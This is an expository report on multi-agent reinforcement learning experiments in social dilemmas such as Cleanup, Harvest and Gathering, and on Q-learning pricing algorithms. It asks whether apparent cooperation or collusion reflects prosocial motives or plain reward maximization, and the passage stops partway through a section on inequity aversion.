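# Prosocial motives and reward maximization in emergent cooperation experiments

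## What do these experiments measure, and what would count as a prosocial motive?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use it to study an old question in economics and biology: how individuals who each pursue their own gain come to cooperate. In a typical experiment, a few agents move around a small grid, collect apples for points, and have some way to help or hurt one another. Some groups do well, while others deplete the resource they depend on. Researchers often describe the successful groups in terms borrowed from human psychology, saying that the agents are altruistic, trust each other, or feel something like guilt about scoring more than the others.

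Anyone who uses words like these is making a claim about why an agent acts as it does. But every one of these agents was trained to maximize a reward, so it is always possible that the agent helped because helping happened to increase its reward. To judge between these explanations, we need to know what the reward is, what game the agents play and what the experimenters record.

### How the agents learn

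An agent in reinforcement learning acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The return is the total reward it collects over an episode, meaning one play of the game from start to reset, and later rewards usually count for less:

$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

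In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) set the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, to 0.99 by default. At that setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full value, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1 percent. Training therefore does very little to reinforce restraint that brings rewards only late in a long episode.

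Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return. In Q-learning, the method in that 2017 paper, a neural network estimates the return from each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one to explore. The training procedure then moves the estimate for the chosen action toward the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Actor-critic methods, common in later studies, adjust the probabilities of actions directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Neither procedure includes instructions about other agents. If an agent ends up leaving the last apple on a tree, either leaving it was associated with higher return during training or training has not yet produced a better policy.

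With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define one by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all players' actions, and a separate reward function for each player. Players usually see only part of the state. Each agent typically learns on its own and treats its co-players, the other agents, as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues state explicitly that their agents do not reason about one another's learning. When a co-player changes its policy, the agent's environment starts to behave differently.

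Extrinsic reward is the reward the game itself gives, such as 1 for each apple. Designers often add an extra term, the intrinsic reward, though sometimes an evolutionary process supplies it. Agents are trained to increase the sum of the two, called the subjective reward. From here on, a self-interested agent means one that learns only from its own extrinsic reward.

### Social dilemmas, from single choices to whole policies

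A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual has a reason to defect although all do better if all cooperate. The simplest version has two players who each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Four payoffs describe it: R (reward) for each player when both cooperate, P (punishment) for each when both defect, S (sucker) for a player who cooperates with a defector, and T (temptation) for a player who defects against a cooperator. The game is a social dilemma when

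- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- and either T > R, which the literature calls greed, or P > S, which it calls fear, or both.

Three classic games, with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use as examples, differ in which temptation they contain.

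| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |

Greed and fear are names for inequalities here. A program can defect in Stag Hunt without being afraid of anything.

Real dilemmas rarely come down to one choice. Overfishing a lake takes thousands of small acts, none of which is "defecting" on its own, and a fisher has to learn how to fish while deciding how much to catch. A sequential social dilemma therefore applies the labels "cooperative" and "defecting" to policies rather than single actions. The experimenter picks a measurable feature of behavior and two thresholds. In Gathering, a two-player game in which players collect apples and can knock each other out with a beam, the feature was how often a policy fires the beam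 while both players are active. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between get no label. The experimenter then plays cooperative and defecting policies against each other many times and averages the returns to estimate R, P, S and T. If the estimates satisfy the inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

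The definition works well for its purpose, but it makes "cooperative" mean only "scores low on this measure". A policy that refrains from firing and a policy too crude to aim get the same label. To estimate payoffs, Leibo and colleagues classed policies as cooperators if they were trained where apples were plentiful or knocking out a rival brought little advantage, and as defectors if they were trained where apples were scarce and knockouts were long. Both groups had learned from the same kind of self-interested reward.

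With more than two players, a payoff matrix becomes unwieldy, so researchers use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It plots one player's payoff against ℓ, the number of other players who cooperate. One line shows what the player gets by joining them, $R_c(\ell+1)$, and a second shows what the player gets by defecting, $R_d(\ell)$. Greed appears as a defection line above the cooperation line when many others cooperate, and fear as a defection line above it when few do. If the defection line is higher everywhere, each player gains by defecting whatever the rest do. This is still a dilemma for the group if each player gets more when everyone cooperates (the right end of the cooperation line) than when everyone defects (the left end of the defection line). Du and colleagues add a quantity that one can read off the diagram, the minimum viable coalition, which is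 the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if everybody defected.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) drew these diagrams for Cleanup and Harvest, the two games that most later work relies on. They altered the environment to obtain policies that reliably cooperated or defected. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small share of the group's reward to encourage them to clean. This is a sound way to check the payoffs, but it means that the "cooperators" in the Harvest diagram were unable to take the last apples.

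### Cleanup and Harvest

Both games run on a two-dimensional grid with five agents, each of which sees a window of 15 by 15 cells. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1. Every agent can also fire a fining beam. If the beam hits another agent, the one that fired loses 1 and the one it hit loses 50, a combined loss equal to the reward from 51 apples. A miss carries no penalty. There is no other extrinsic reward, so agents get none for cleaning, restraint or sharing.

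Cleanup is a public goods game, in which individuals give something up to provide a resource everyone can use. Apples grow in a field, and their growth depends on a river some distance away. At each step, waste enters the river with probability 0.5 until it covers 40 percent of the river, the saturation point. The apples' growth rate falls linearly as waste builds up, reaching zero at saturation. Each episode begins with the river saturated, so no apples grow until an agent leaves the field and clears waste with a cleaning beam. While one agent cleans, the others can stay in the field and eat apples.

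Harvest is a commons game in which individuals share a stock of apples that recovers only if they leave enough of it. The chance that an apple grows back in an empty spot depends on how many other apples are within two moves of it. Each step, that chance is 0.05 with three or more such neighbors (an average wait of about 20 steps), 0.02 with two (50 steps), and 0.005 with one (200 steps). With none, the apple never grows back before the episode ends at 1,000 steps. Picking the last apples in a patch therefore brings a small immediate reward but destroys the patch for everyone.

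The game descends from one in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). In that earlier game, the beam removed the agent it hit from play for 25 steps but imposed no fine, and the shooter lost only the time spent aiming. The difference matters when comparing results, because later papers use the names Commons, Harvest and Commons Harvest for closely related games.

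Both dilemmas are intertemporal: defection is the best choice over a short enough horizon, and the damage comes later. In Harvest, an agent cooperates by leaving apples unpicked, which it may do out of restraint, because it is clumsy, or because other agents have driven it away. In Cleanup, an agent has to go to the river and clean it, which appears more deliberate. Cleaning still need not show concern for the group, because the cleaner eats apples too and there are none to eat when the river is saturated, so some cleaning can increase the cleaner's own reward.

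### What the scores record

Each agent has its own reward, so no single number summarizes a group's performance. Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures, and most later studies use some of them. Here, $R^i$ is the undiscounted sum of agent i's rewards over an episode, N is the number of agents and T is the number of steps.

Collective return, also known as efficiency, adds up everyone's rewards and divides by the length of the episode:

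$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i$$

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' standard measure of inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_{i} R^i}$$

The equality score E is 1 if five agents collect 20 apples each, and 0.2 if one of them collects all 100. The formula assumes that no agent's total reward is negative, but a single fine of 50 can make it negative. Two agents with returns of 10 and −5, for example, get a score of −0.5, which has no clear meaning.

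Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that harvests evenly through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, while one that strips the field evenly over the first 200 steps scores about 100. Perolat and colleagues also measured peace, the average number of agents not serving a time-out. For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues counted the waste cells that agents cleaned.

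All of these measures describe what happened to the group, and the original experiment shows that they can improve without any prosocial motive. Perolat and colleagues trained self-interested agents and tracked the measures during training. At first the agents moved at random, and efficiency was close to the highest level it would reach because they were too inept to exhaust the apples. Then they learned to harvest well. After about 900 episodes of training, the stock began to collapse in every episode, and at the low point agents gathered less than half as much as they had by moving at random. From roughly episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and slightly passed their starting levels. They recovered because the agents had learned to shoot each other with a beam, not because they had learned restraint. Each hit took a harvester out of the game for a while, which relieved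 the pressure on the apples. The peace score fell steadily as the other two rose, and with the beam disabled, the learned policies were much less sustainable.

The same point applies to a single agent in a variant where only one of twelve agents could use the beam. That agent settled in a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably. It did well on the sustainability measure and also collected more apples than the agents it excluded.

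Equality is also a poor sign of fairness, since five equally fast agents that wipe out the field together score a perfect 1. The amount of waste cleaned comes closest to recording an act that helps others, but it is the same whether an agent cleans to help the group or to get food for itself. Du and colleagues reviewed the measures in use, found little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness, and judged many of the metrics task-specific or subjective. Better metrics would help with comparing algorithms, but they would still measure outcomes.

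### Four meanings of altruism

Part of the trouble is that "altruism" has at least four meanings, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

In its plainest use, "altruism" describes behavior that benefits another and leaves the actor worse off. The game of Coins, which McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) used with human players in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, is a clear example. Two players of different colors pick up colored coins. Any coin gives the player who takes it a reward of 1, but if it has the other player's color, the other player loses 2. Leaving such a coin therefore means giving up 1 to save the other player 2. Showing behavioral altruism in an artificial agent requires only the returns under its actual policy and under the alternatives available to it. The time horizon complicates this comparison. If the other player responds by leaving coins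 too, the sacrifice was an investment, and the agent may be no worse off over the whole episode.

Biologists call a trait altruistic if it lowers its bearer's reproductive success and raises another's, regardless of intentions, so even a bacterium can be altruistic. For the term to apply to agents, they would have to belong to a population whose members pass on their traits at rates that depend on how well they do. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights and no agent leaves offspring, so the biological sense is at most a metaphor there. A few experiments do add selection. Du and colleagues describe one, by Wang and others, that evolved the intrinsic part of the reward, and cooperation emerged in the version with selection between groups. In such an experiment, one can ask whether an inherited reward term reduces the number of copies its carrier leaves.

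Economists and most people in this field mean a social preference, a dependence of an agent's subjective reward or utility on what others receive. Du and colleagues note that the technical usage drops the everyday idea of self-sacrifice: the agent "cares" about others' welfare, possibly at no expense to itself. In the standard form, a weight β mixes the agent's own reward with the group's average:

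$$\text{subjective reward} = (1-\beta)\times\text{own reward} + \beta\times\text{group average}$$

With five agents and β at 0.5, an apple the agent eats itself is worth 0.6 to it and an apple a co-player eats is worth 0.1. Whether an artificial agent has a preference of this kind is the easiest of these questions to answer, because the designer wrote it into the reward function, where anyone can check it. This term shows what training rewarded, but not how the resulting policy works or whether it would help anyone in a new situation.

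The remaining meaning is an aim at another's good for its own sake, not as a means to one's own gain, which is what people usually have in mind when they praise somebody. This report uses "prosocial motive" only in this sense, which is much harder for an artificial agent to meet. Something inside the agent would have to track how the other is doing, as distinct from cues that merely predict the agent's own reward, and it would have to steer the agent's choices, including in situations that training never covered. The agent would also have to keep helping when doing so no longer led to anything else it was after. One could require feeling or consciousness as well, but an agent that fails these conditions would fail that stricter test too. Leibo and colleagues did not claim that their agents had such motives. They wrote that these simple learners have no internal variables directly corresponding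 to the factors psychologists use to explain human cooperation, such as trust or concern for others.

Any of these can occur without the others. Someone who tries to help but makes things worse has the motive without producing the benefit. A self-interested agent may leave its co-player's coins because it is too clumsy to reach them, and so lose reward, with no social preference in its reward function. An agent with β at 0.5 may raise the average most by eating apples as fast as it can, because it is nearest to them, and it then behaves exactly like a selfish agent. So when a paper reports altruistic agents, readers can't tell from the word "altruistic" alone whether it has shown an act that lowers the agent's own reward, an inherited trait, or a term in a reward function.

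### How motive words get attached to results

The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about this habit in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers often called a procedure UNDERSTAND or a data structure GOAL, then treated the name as evidence of what the program did. He suggested calling the procedure something like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood.

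McDermott's test applies to much of the vocabulary of cooperation research. Hughes and colleagues add two penalties to the reward, one for receiving less than co-players and one for receiving more. They introduce these as what one may "colloquially" think of as reductionist models of envy and guilt. In the discussion at the end of the same paper, they drop the qualification and write of "our guilty agents". Five years later, the review by Du and colleagues calls the two terms guilt and envy without qualification, with parameters that set how important each is. Nobody claimed that the agents feel guilty, but the word became the normal name for a subtraction from reward. Under McDermott's rule, the result would be that agents clean more of the river if they lose reward by G0034, which grows as they get ahead of their co-players. That is still an interesting result, though it no longer sounds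 like a discovery about conscience.

The same vocabulary appears in titles and labels. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation* names an attitude that economists attribute to people, and the algorithms in Du and colleagues' survey include "Prosocial" and "Competitive altruism". Accounts for the public go a little further. DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory behind much of this work, announced its 2017 experiments in a post by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), *Understanding Agent Cooperation*. In the post, agents with enough apples "learn to peacefully coexist", and the graph of how often they fire the beam has "aggressiveness" on its axis. The post also compares the trained agents to *homo economicus*, the purely self-interested person of economic theory, which is closer to how they were built.

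Readers are inclined to accept such language because people readily attribute intentions to software. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, ran nine studies with 3,300 participants. In one small study, people ascribed more intention, and more of "a mind of its own", to systems such as virtual assistants and game-playing programs than to ordinary tools with similar uses. In the last and largest study, 1,040 people played two rounds of a graded Prisoner's Dilemma with trained agents. Each player held 10 tokens and could pass any number to the other, and every token passed became five. Participants first rated their partner's warmth on a five-point scale from a written description, before seeing any of its choices. Agents whose training reward gave the most weight to the partner's outcome averaged 3.08, and those whose reward gave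 it the least averaged 2.26. After two rounds of play, the agents' reward schemes accounted for a much larger share of the differences in warmth ratings, which suggests that participants also picked up the difference from the agents' behavior.

Impressions of warmth therefore track how well an agent's reward lines up with the interests of the person judging it, but they are a poor guide to anything beyond that. Participants' comments in the 2022 Coins experiments show this. The researchers compared agents that had learned from their own reward alone with agents whose reward also favored equal outcomes for both players. Participants found the second kind much warmer. One called such an agent "too nice" and felt bad about taking its points. Another felt "anger and hatred" toward an agent of the first kind, which was "being hateful and mean", and wanted to download the program's code to erase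 the character. That agent's reward contained no term for the other player's losses. It had learned to collect coins but had never discovered in training that their color mattered.

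## Can selfish agents look cooperative without any regard for others?

An agent can look kinder than it is, just as the agent in Coins looked more hateful than it was. An agent trained only on its own extrinsic reward may wait for a partner, hold its fire or leave a resource to recover, and observers will readily see goodwill. This behavior has at least four other possible explanations. Cooperating may bring the agent more reward. Defecting may bring more reward but require a skill the agent hasn't learned. The agent may have stopped exploring before it discovered that defecting brings more reward. Or it may share a neural network with its co-players, so that none of them can change without the others.

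### When cooperation pays

In Stag Hunt, with the payoffs given earlier, a cooperator gets 4 if its partner cooperates and 0 if not, while a defector gets 3 or 1. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 4p + 0(1-p) = 4p \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 3p + 1(1-p) = 2p + 1$$

If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields an average reward of 4p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so cooperating is at least as good when p is one half or more. Against a partner that cooperates 90 percent of the time, the averages are 3.6 for cooperating and 2.8 for defecting, and a self-interested agent learns to cooperate as it would learn any other rewarded behavior. If the partner cooperates only 30 percent of the time, the averages are 1.2 and 1.6, and the same agent learns to defect. When two agents begin by choosing at random, both choices have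 the same average reward, so a few chance successes early in training can determine whether the pair learns to cooperate or defect. Two pairs with the same rewards and dispositions may therefore end up behaving in opposite ways.

Wolfpack, the second game in the 2017 experiments by Leibo and colleagues, has something of this structure. Two agents, the wolves, chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Increasing either the radius or the bonus for a joint capture raised the average number of wolves present at a capture. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before striking. The larger reward for a joint capture can explain the waiting without any regard for the partner. This explanation doesn't cover every version of the game, however. When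 Leibo and colleagues estimated the payoffs, some settings of Wolfpack were Stag Hunts, but others were games of Chicken or Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which a wolf gains by defecting on a cooperator.

How well self-interested agents do as a group depends heavily on the game. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses nine social dilemmas to compare agents trained on individual rewards with agents trained on a common reward that gives every agent credit for the group's total. In Coop Mining, which the paper classes as a stag hunt, iron ore gives 1 to whoever mines it, and gold gives 8 to each of two to four agents that work on it within three steps of one another. Groups with individual rewards earned 446 on average, compared with 726 for groups with the common reward, partly because a defector has more iron to itself when enough others are mining gold. In the paper's version of Cleanup,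 groups with individual rewards earned 0 and groups with the common reward earned 970.

A selfish agent can also benefit from restraint. Perolat and colleagues put a single agent on a small map where careless harvesting could wipe out the apples. It learned a nearly optimal way to harvest sustainably, with no other agent there to benefit. When many agents share a map, most of the gain from leaving an apple goes to others, so the incentive for restraint weakens. It returns when an agent can keep the others out. On maps with walled, single-entrance regions, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. Inequality was higher on these maps than on maps with more entrances or no walls.

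A hunting study goes further and compares selfish agents directly with agents that share. Zhao, Tang and colleagues, in *Sharing is Not Needed*, trained groups of simulated predators to chase a prey that was itself learning to escape. A bite killed the prey one time in five, and only a kill earned the predators anything. The researchers varied how the group divided the reward. A predator at distance $d_i$ from the kill received a share proportional to

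$$(d_i + 1 - k)^{-s}$$

where k is the smallest possible distance between two agents and s is a "selfish index". At s = 0 all predators receive equal shares. At s = 2, a predator one unit beyond the minimum distance gets a quarter as much as one right beside the kill. At the highest setting, 10,000, practically everything goes to the nearest predator. Each predator also paid a cost for the force it used in moving.

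More selfish predators made more kills. Selfish groups made steadily more kills as the group grew, while groups with equal shares made no more, or even fewer. When movement carried more than a small penalty, predators with equal shares hardly moved, since each could collect its share without running. In one illustrated hunt, a predator heads for a position that may cut off the prey instead of running straight at it. A predator rewarded only for being nearest to the kill has a reason to go where the prey is about to be, so this move could be selfish even though it looks like taking a role for the team.

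Zhao and colleagues then took predators that had learned to hunt well under individual rewards and trained them for another 60,000 episodes with equal shares, and kills fell. They concluded that coordinated hunting with shared rewards is not a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own, and suggested free-riding as the likely cause. That conclusion is too strong, because kills also fell when movement carried no penalty. In that case, predators with equal shares all have the same payoff, so none can gain by departing from the team's best policy against a given prey. A better explanation there is the credit assignment problem, which Guo and colleagues also raise about common rewards. A predator rewarded for every kill can learn little from the reward about whether its own movements helped. The study does support the narrower claim that predators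 can coordinate a hunt without a stake in what the others receive, and that adding one can make the hunting worse.

### When defecting takes more skill

Gathering, the other game in the 2017 experiments, shows the role of skill. A player hit twice by the beam is removed from the game for a while, but the hit itself doesn't change either player's reward. The only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a time. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of independent deep Q-networks for 40 million steps, with each agent using its own neural network and learning from its own experience. They varied how fast apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out. Agents fired more often where apples were scarce or removals were long. Most of these differences appeared early in training, and later changes in an agent's rate of fire were nearly always increases.

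The researchers got these results by changing the environment. In a further experiment, they kept the reward rules the same and changed the agents. Defection here means firing the beam in Gathering and capturing the prey alone in Wolfpack.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | More defection | More defection |
| Ten times as much stored experience to learn from | Less defection | Less defection |
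| Larger neural network | More defection | Less defection |

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were less cooperative, although patience often helps to sustain cooperation in the theory of repeated games. Psychologists also count concern for future consequences among the factors that may influence cooperation in people. In Gathering, the payoff from firing comes late, because the shooter first has to aim and collects the extra apples only after its rival has gone. An apple collected 25 steps after the shot keeps about 78 percent of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 7 percent with a factor of 0.9. An agent that discounts the future steeply therefore has less reason to learn to attack. Leibo and colleagues offered this reasoning only for Gathering and did not explain why the effect also appeared in Wolfpack.

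Each agent learns from a stored batch of recent steps, which held 100,000 steps in the smaller version and a million in the larger. A larger batch gives the agent more practice with the other agent's behavior. The researchers suggested that in Gathering this practice helps an agent dodge the beam more than aim it. In Wolfpack it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in the apple-gathering game but more cooperative in Wolfpack, which is the most informative of the three results. Leibo and colleagues explained it by how hard each behavior is to learn. Collecting apples peacefully takes almost no attention to the other player, whereas hitting a moving rival does, so a small network learns the peaceful policy more easily. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because a cooperator has to attend to its partner, while a lone hunter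 can ignore it. They did not measure the difficulty of each behavior separately, so this remains an interpretation, but it is a good one because it accounts for both effects with a single idea. To explain the results by goodwill, one would have to assume that a larger network makes agents less kind in one game and kinder in the other.

An agent's behavior is poor evidence that it cares about its rival or wishes it harm. An agent with a small network seldom tags its rival and so looks peaceful, but a larger network trained on the same reward tags more. The larger network has not lost any regard for the rival, because the reward never included any. Nor does tagging show malice. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even the agents that gave most weight to the future did not learn to tag, though an agent that valued its rival's losses would still have had a reason to.

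The agents in Perolat and colleagues' commons experiment also looked peaceful at first, before they learned how the beam could benefit them. They initially found no use for it, quickly learned not to fire it, and took it up only when apples became scarce. The researchers later compared policies that tag with policies that don't, much like defectors and cooperators. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers regardless of how many agents did each. The only equilibrium was for everyone to tag, although the group as a whole did best when seven of its members did not.

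### When the agent never finds the better option

An agent that is able to defect may still cooperate because it underestimates the reward for defecting. Suppose two Q-learning agents without memory play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 4 for defecting on a cooperator and 1 each for mutual defection). One agent currently values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1, because it last tried defecting when its partner was defecting too. Its partner now cooperates. Each time the agent defects at random to explore, it receives 4 and moves its estimate 15 percent of the way toward that figure, if we ignore later rewards. The estimate rises from 1 to 1.45, then to 1.83, 2.16, 2.43, 2.67 and 2.87, and it passes 3 only on the seventh try. Experimenters usually reduce exploration as training goes on. If exploration ends after the sixth try, the agent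 keeps cooperating indefinitely, although defecting would earn it more against this partner.

Economists have argued over a case like this for several years. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments with Q-learning programs that set prices for competing firms. In the standard version, two firms each choose from 15 prices after seeing both firms' last prices. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. When the researchers forced one firm to undercut the other for one period, the rival cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the old level. The researchers interpreted this as a strategy of punishing deviations and then forgiving them. This interpretation matters because the legal economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion as requiring a scheme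 that rewards firms for keeping prices high and punishes them for departing from those prices, a definition quoted in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024).

Abada and Lambin (2020) found the same seemingly collusive outcomes among algorithms that trade stored electricity, and showed that these could have a simpler cause, imperfect exploration. Other work supports this explanation. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that programs can also arrive at high prices when they keep no record of past prices and so can't punish a price cut. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices among short-sighted agents fell to the competitive level when each agent also updated its estimates for prices it had not charged, which gave it the information that poor exploration leaves out.

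Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accepted part of this argument in *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023). They agreed that high prices sometimes appear where collusion is impossible by design, and called such cases spurious. But they maintained that under other rates and modes of exploration the algorithms learn genuinely collusive strategies, and they counted their own 2020 results as examples.

The most thorough test so far, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, October 2026), trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market, then examined their policies with learning switched off. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67. The original pattern reappeared. After one agent was forced to undercut, its rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98 percent of pairs. The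 undercut also lost money overall in 92 percent of pairs, as the punishment interpretation requires.

Other results don't fit that reading well. Forcing a firm to *raise* its price to the monopoly level set off the same price drop in 960 pairs. The researchers concede that a punishment rule may react to any departure from the agreed price, so this result alone doesn't refute the reading. They also matched each agent with a scripted rival that would keep its price high until undercut and then charge the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents had undercut the rival and permanently lost its cooperation. The researchers then calculated the most profitable policy against each frozen partner, and it earned on average 17.5 percent more than the agent's own policy. Only one pair in the whole population had two agents that couldn't gain by changing their policies.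 High prices lasted because the agents had stopped trying alternatives before they found the more profitable ones.

The rival's response therefore makes a single undercut unprofitable, but it does not deter a firm that plans several moves ahead. The high prices also depended on the agents having trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

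These findings concern one simple algorithm that stores its estimates in a table, and better learners may behave differently. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic agents, which set prices on a continuous scale and learn about nearby prices from each observation. They could reach high prices within about 50,000 periods, roughly a twentieth of the time the older programs needed. In 36 percent of simulations, learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable, and in the rest the available gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent. This is the best current evidence that learners of this kind can arrive at real punishment. However, the 36 percent figure covers only one-period deviations, which were also unprofitable in most of the Q-learning pairs, and longer plans could still exploit those pairs. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic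 Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) still bases its remedy on punishment, but describes it as a modeling assumption and not an established property.

Imperfect exploration now explains more of the evidence than collusion does, at least for the Q-learning programs. In both these experiments and the apple games, researchers saw a stable, mutually profitable pattern, observed one agent respond when another departed from it, and gave the response a name that implies a purpose.

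### When agents share a network

To save computing time, researchers often train one neural network and have every agent use it, an arrangement called parameter sharing. The agents therefore change together during training. Whether they cooperate because each is in effect playing against itself depends on how training assigns credit.

In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, let an agent cooperate with probability x and its partner with probability y. The agent's expected payoff works out to

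$$1 - x + 3y$$

If one agent alone raises its probability of cooperating by 0.1, it loses 0.1 in expected reward. If a change to a shared network raises both agents' probabilities by 0.1, each gains 0.2. A training method that made random changes to the shared network and kept those that increased the average return would therefore produce cooperation, even if each agent's reward counted only its own payoff. Most methods instead credit each agent with the consequences of its own actions and treat the co-player's behavior as fixed, so every agent's experience still pushes the shared network toward defection.

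By this reasoning, sharing a network should make little difference under ordinary training. Among the studies discussed here, only Guo and colleagues tested this directly. They trained a standard actor-critic algorithm with shared and with separate networks and reported "essentially identical convergence behavior". They tested only one algorithm, so sharing may still matter in other settings. It could matter most in a Stag Hunt, where agents that share a network change together and so are sure to settle on the same convention.

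Separate networks don't guarantee independence. Agents that learn at the same time make correlated errors in estimating the value of their actions, because each agent's reward depends on what the other is doing. Banchio and Mantegazza, whose model Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarize, call this effect spontaneous coupling. It can keep prices high without threats or shared weights.

Agents can also learn to cooperate without sharing a network. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) gave each of 32 agents its own network and trained it on its own payoffs in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent met only its neighbors in a web of connections. When the web was random and each possible link existed with a probability above 0.2, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Sparser webs with longer paths between agents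 allowed more cooperation. The paper opens with blood donation as an example of altruism, but its agents received no reward when a neighbor benefited.

### What longer training, wider exploration and larger networks should change

The four explanations predict different things when training conditions change. Each entry below describes what should happen to the observed level of cooperation if its explanation is correct and everything else stays the same.

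| Explanation | Longer training | Wider exploration | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation pays | Stays | Stays, unless random moves spoil the coordination | Stays, or rises if coordinating is hard |
| Defection is harder to learn | Falls as skill improves | Falls if it gives more practice at defecting | Falls |
| Exploration was too poor | Stays, if exploration has ended | Falls | No clear prediction |
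| Agents share a network | Stays | Falls if agents explore separately | Falls if the network can tell the agents apart |

For a shared network, the more direct check is to train the agents again with separate ones.

Longer training is the easiest change to make. If Perolat and colleagues had stopped at episode 800, they would have reported peaceful groups with plenty of apples and missed the collapse and the fighting. But agents can train for longer without exploring more. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five further pairs until their policies stopped changing, the average gain from the best deviation was still 10.4 percent, down from 17.5 percent.

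*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports that Q-learning programs show no collusion if they explore enough. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) let each program's owner choose how much it explored, and showed that both owners still earned more than the competitive payoff in every equilibrium. These results are compatible if removing the high prices takes more exploration than a self-interested owner would choose.

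Poor exploration can hide the gain from defecting, but it can also keep agents from finding a way to cooperate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200 without lengthening the training, so the agents tried each combination of prices less often. The price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23 because the pairs had too little experience of each combination to settle easily on a high price.

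The effect of a larger network is ambiguous in the same way, as the opposite results in Gathering and Wolfpack show. Experimenters who use this test should therefore say beforehand which behavior they expect to be harder to learn, and check it separately, for instance by training one agent against a scripted partner. Otherwise they could explain either a rise or a fall in cooperation after the fact.

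## Does inequity aversion show that agents care about fairness?

Most agents in the experiments above learned from their own reward alone, so concern for others could not explain their behavior. Some researchers instead build that concern into the reward. In the best-known example, Hughes and colleagues trained agents that lose reward when they earn either less or more than their co-players. Groups of these agents did much better than self-interested ones at keeping the river clean in Cleanup and the apples growing in Harvest. Whether these agents are fair-minded depends on what the penalty trains them to do and why it helped the group.

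### A penalty for unequal rewards

The penalty comes from economics. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people care about their own payoff and also about how it compares with everyone else's. In a group of N players, the utility of player i is

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i$$

with

$$B_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}[r_j - r_i]_+ \qquad\qquad A_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}[r_i - r_j]_+$$

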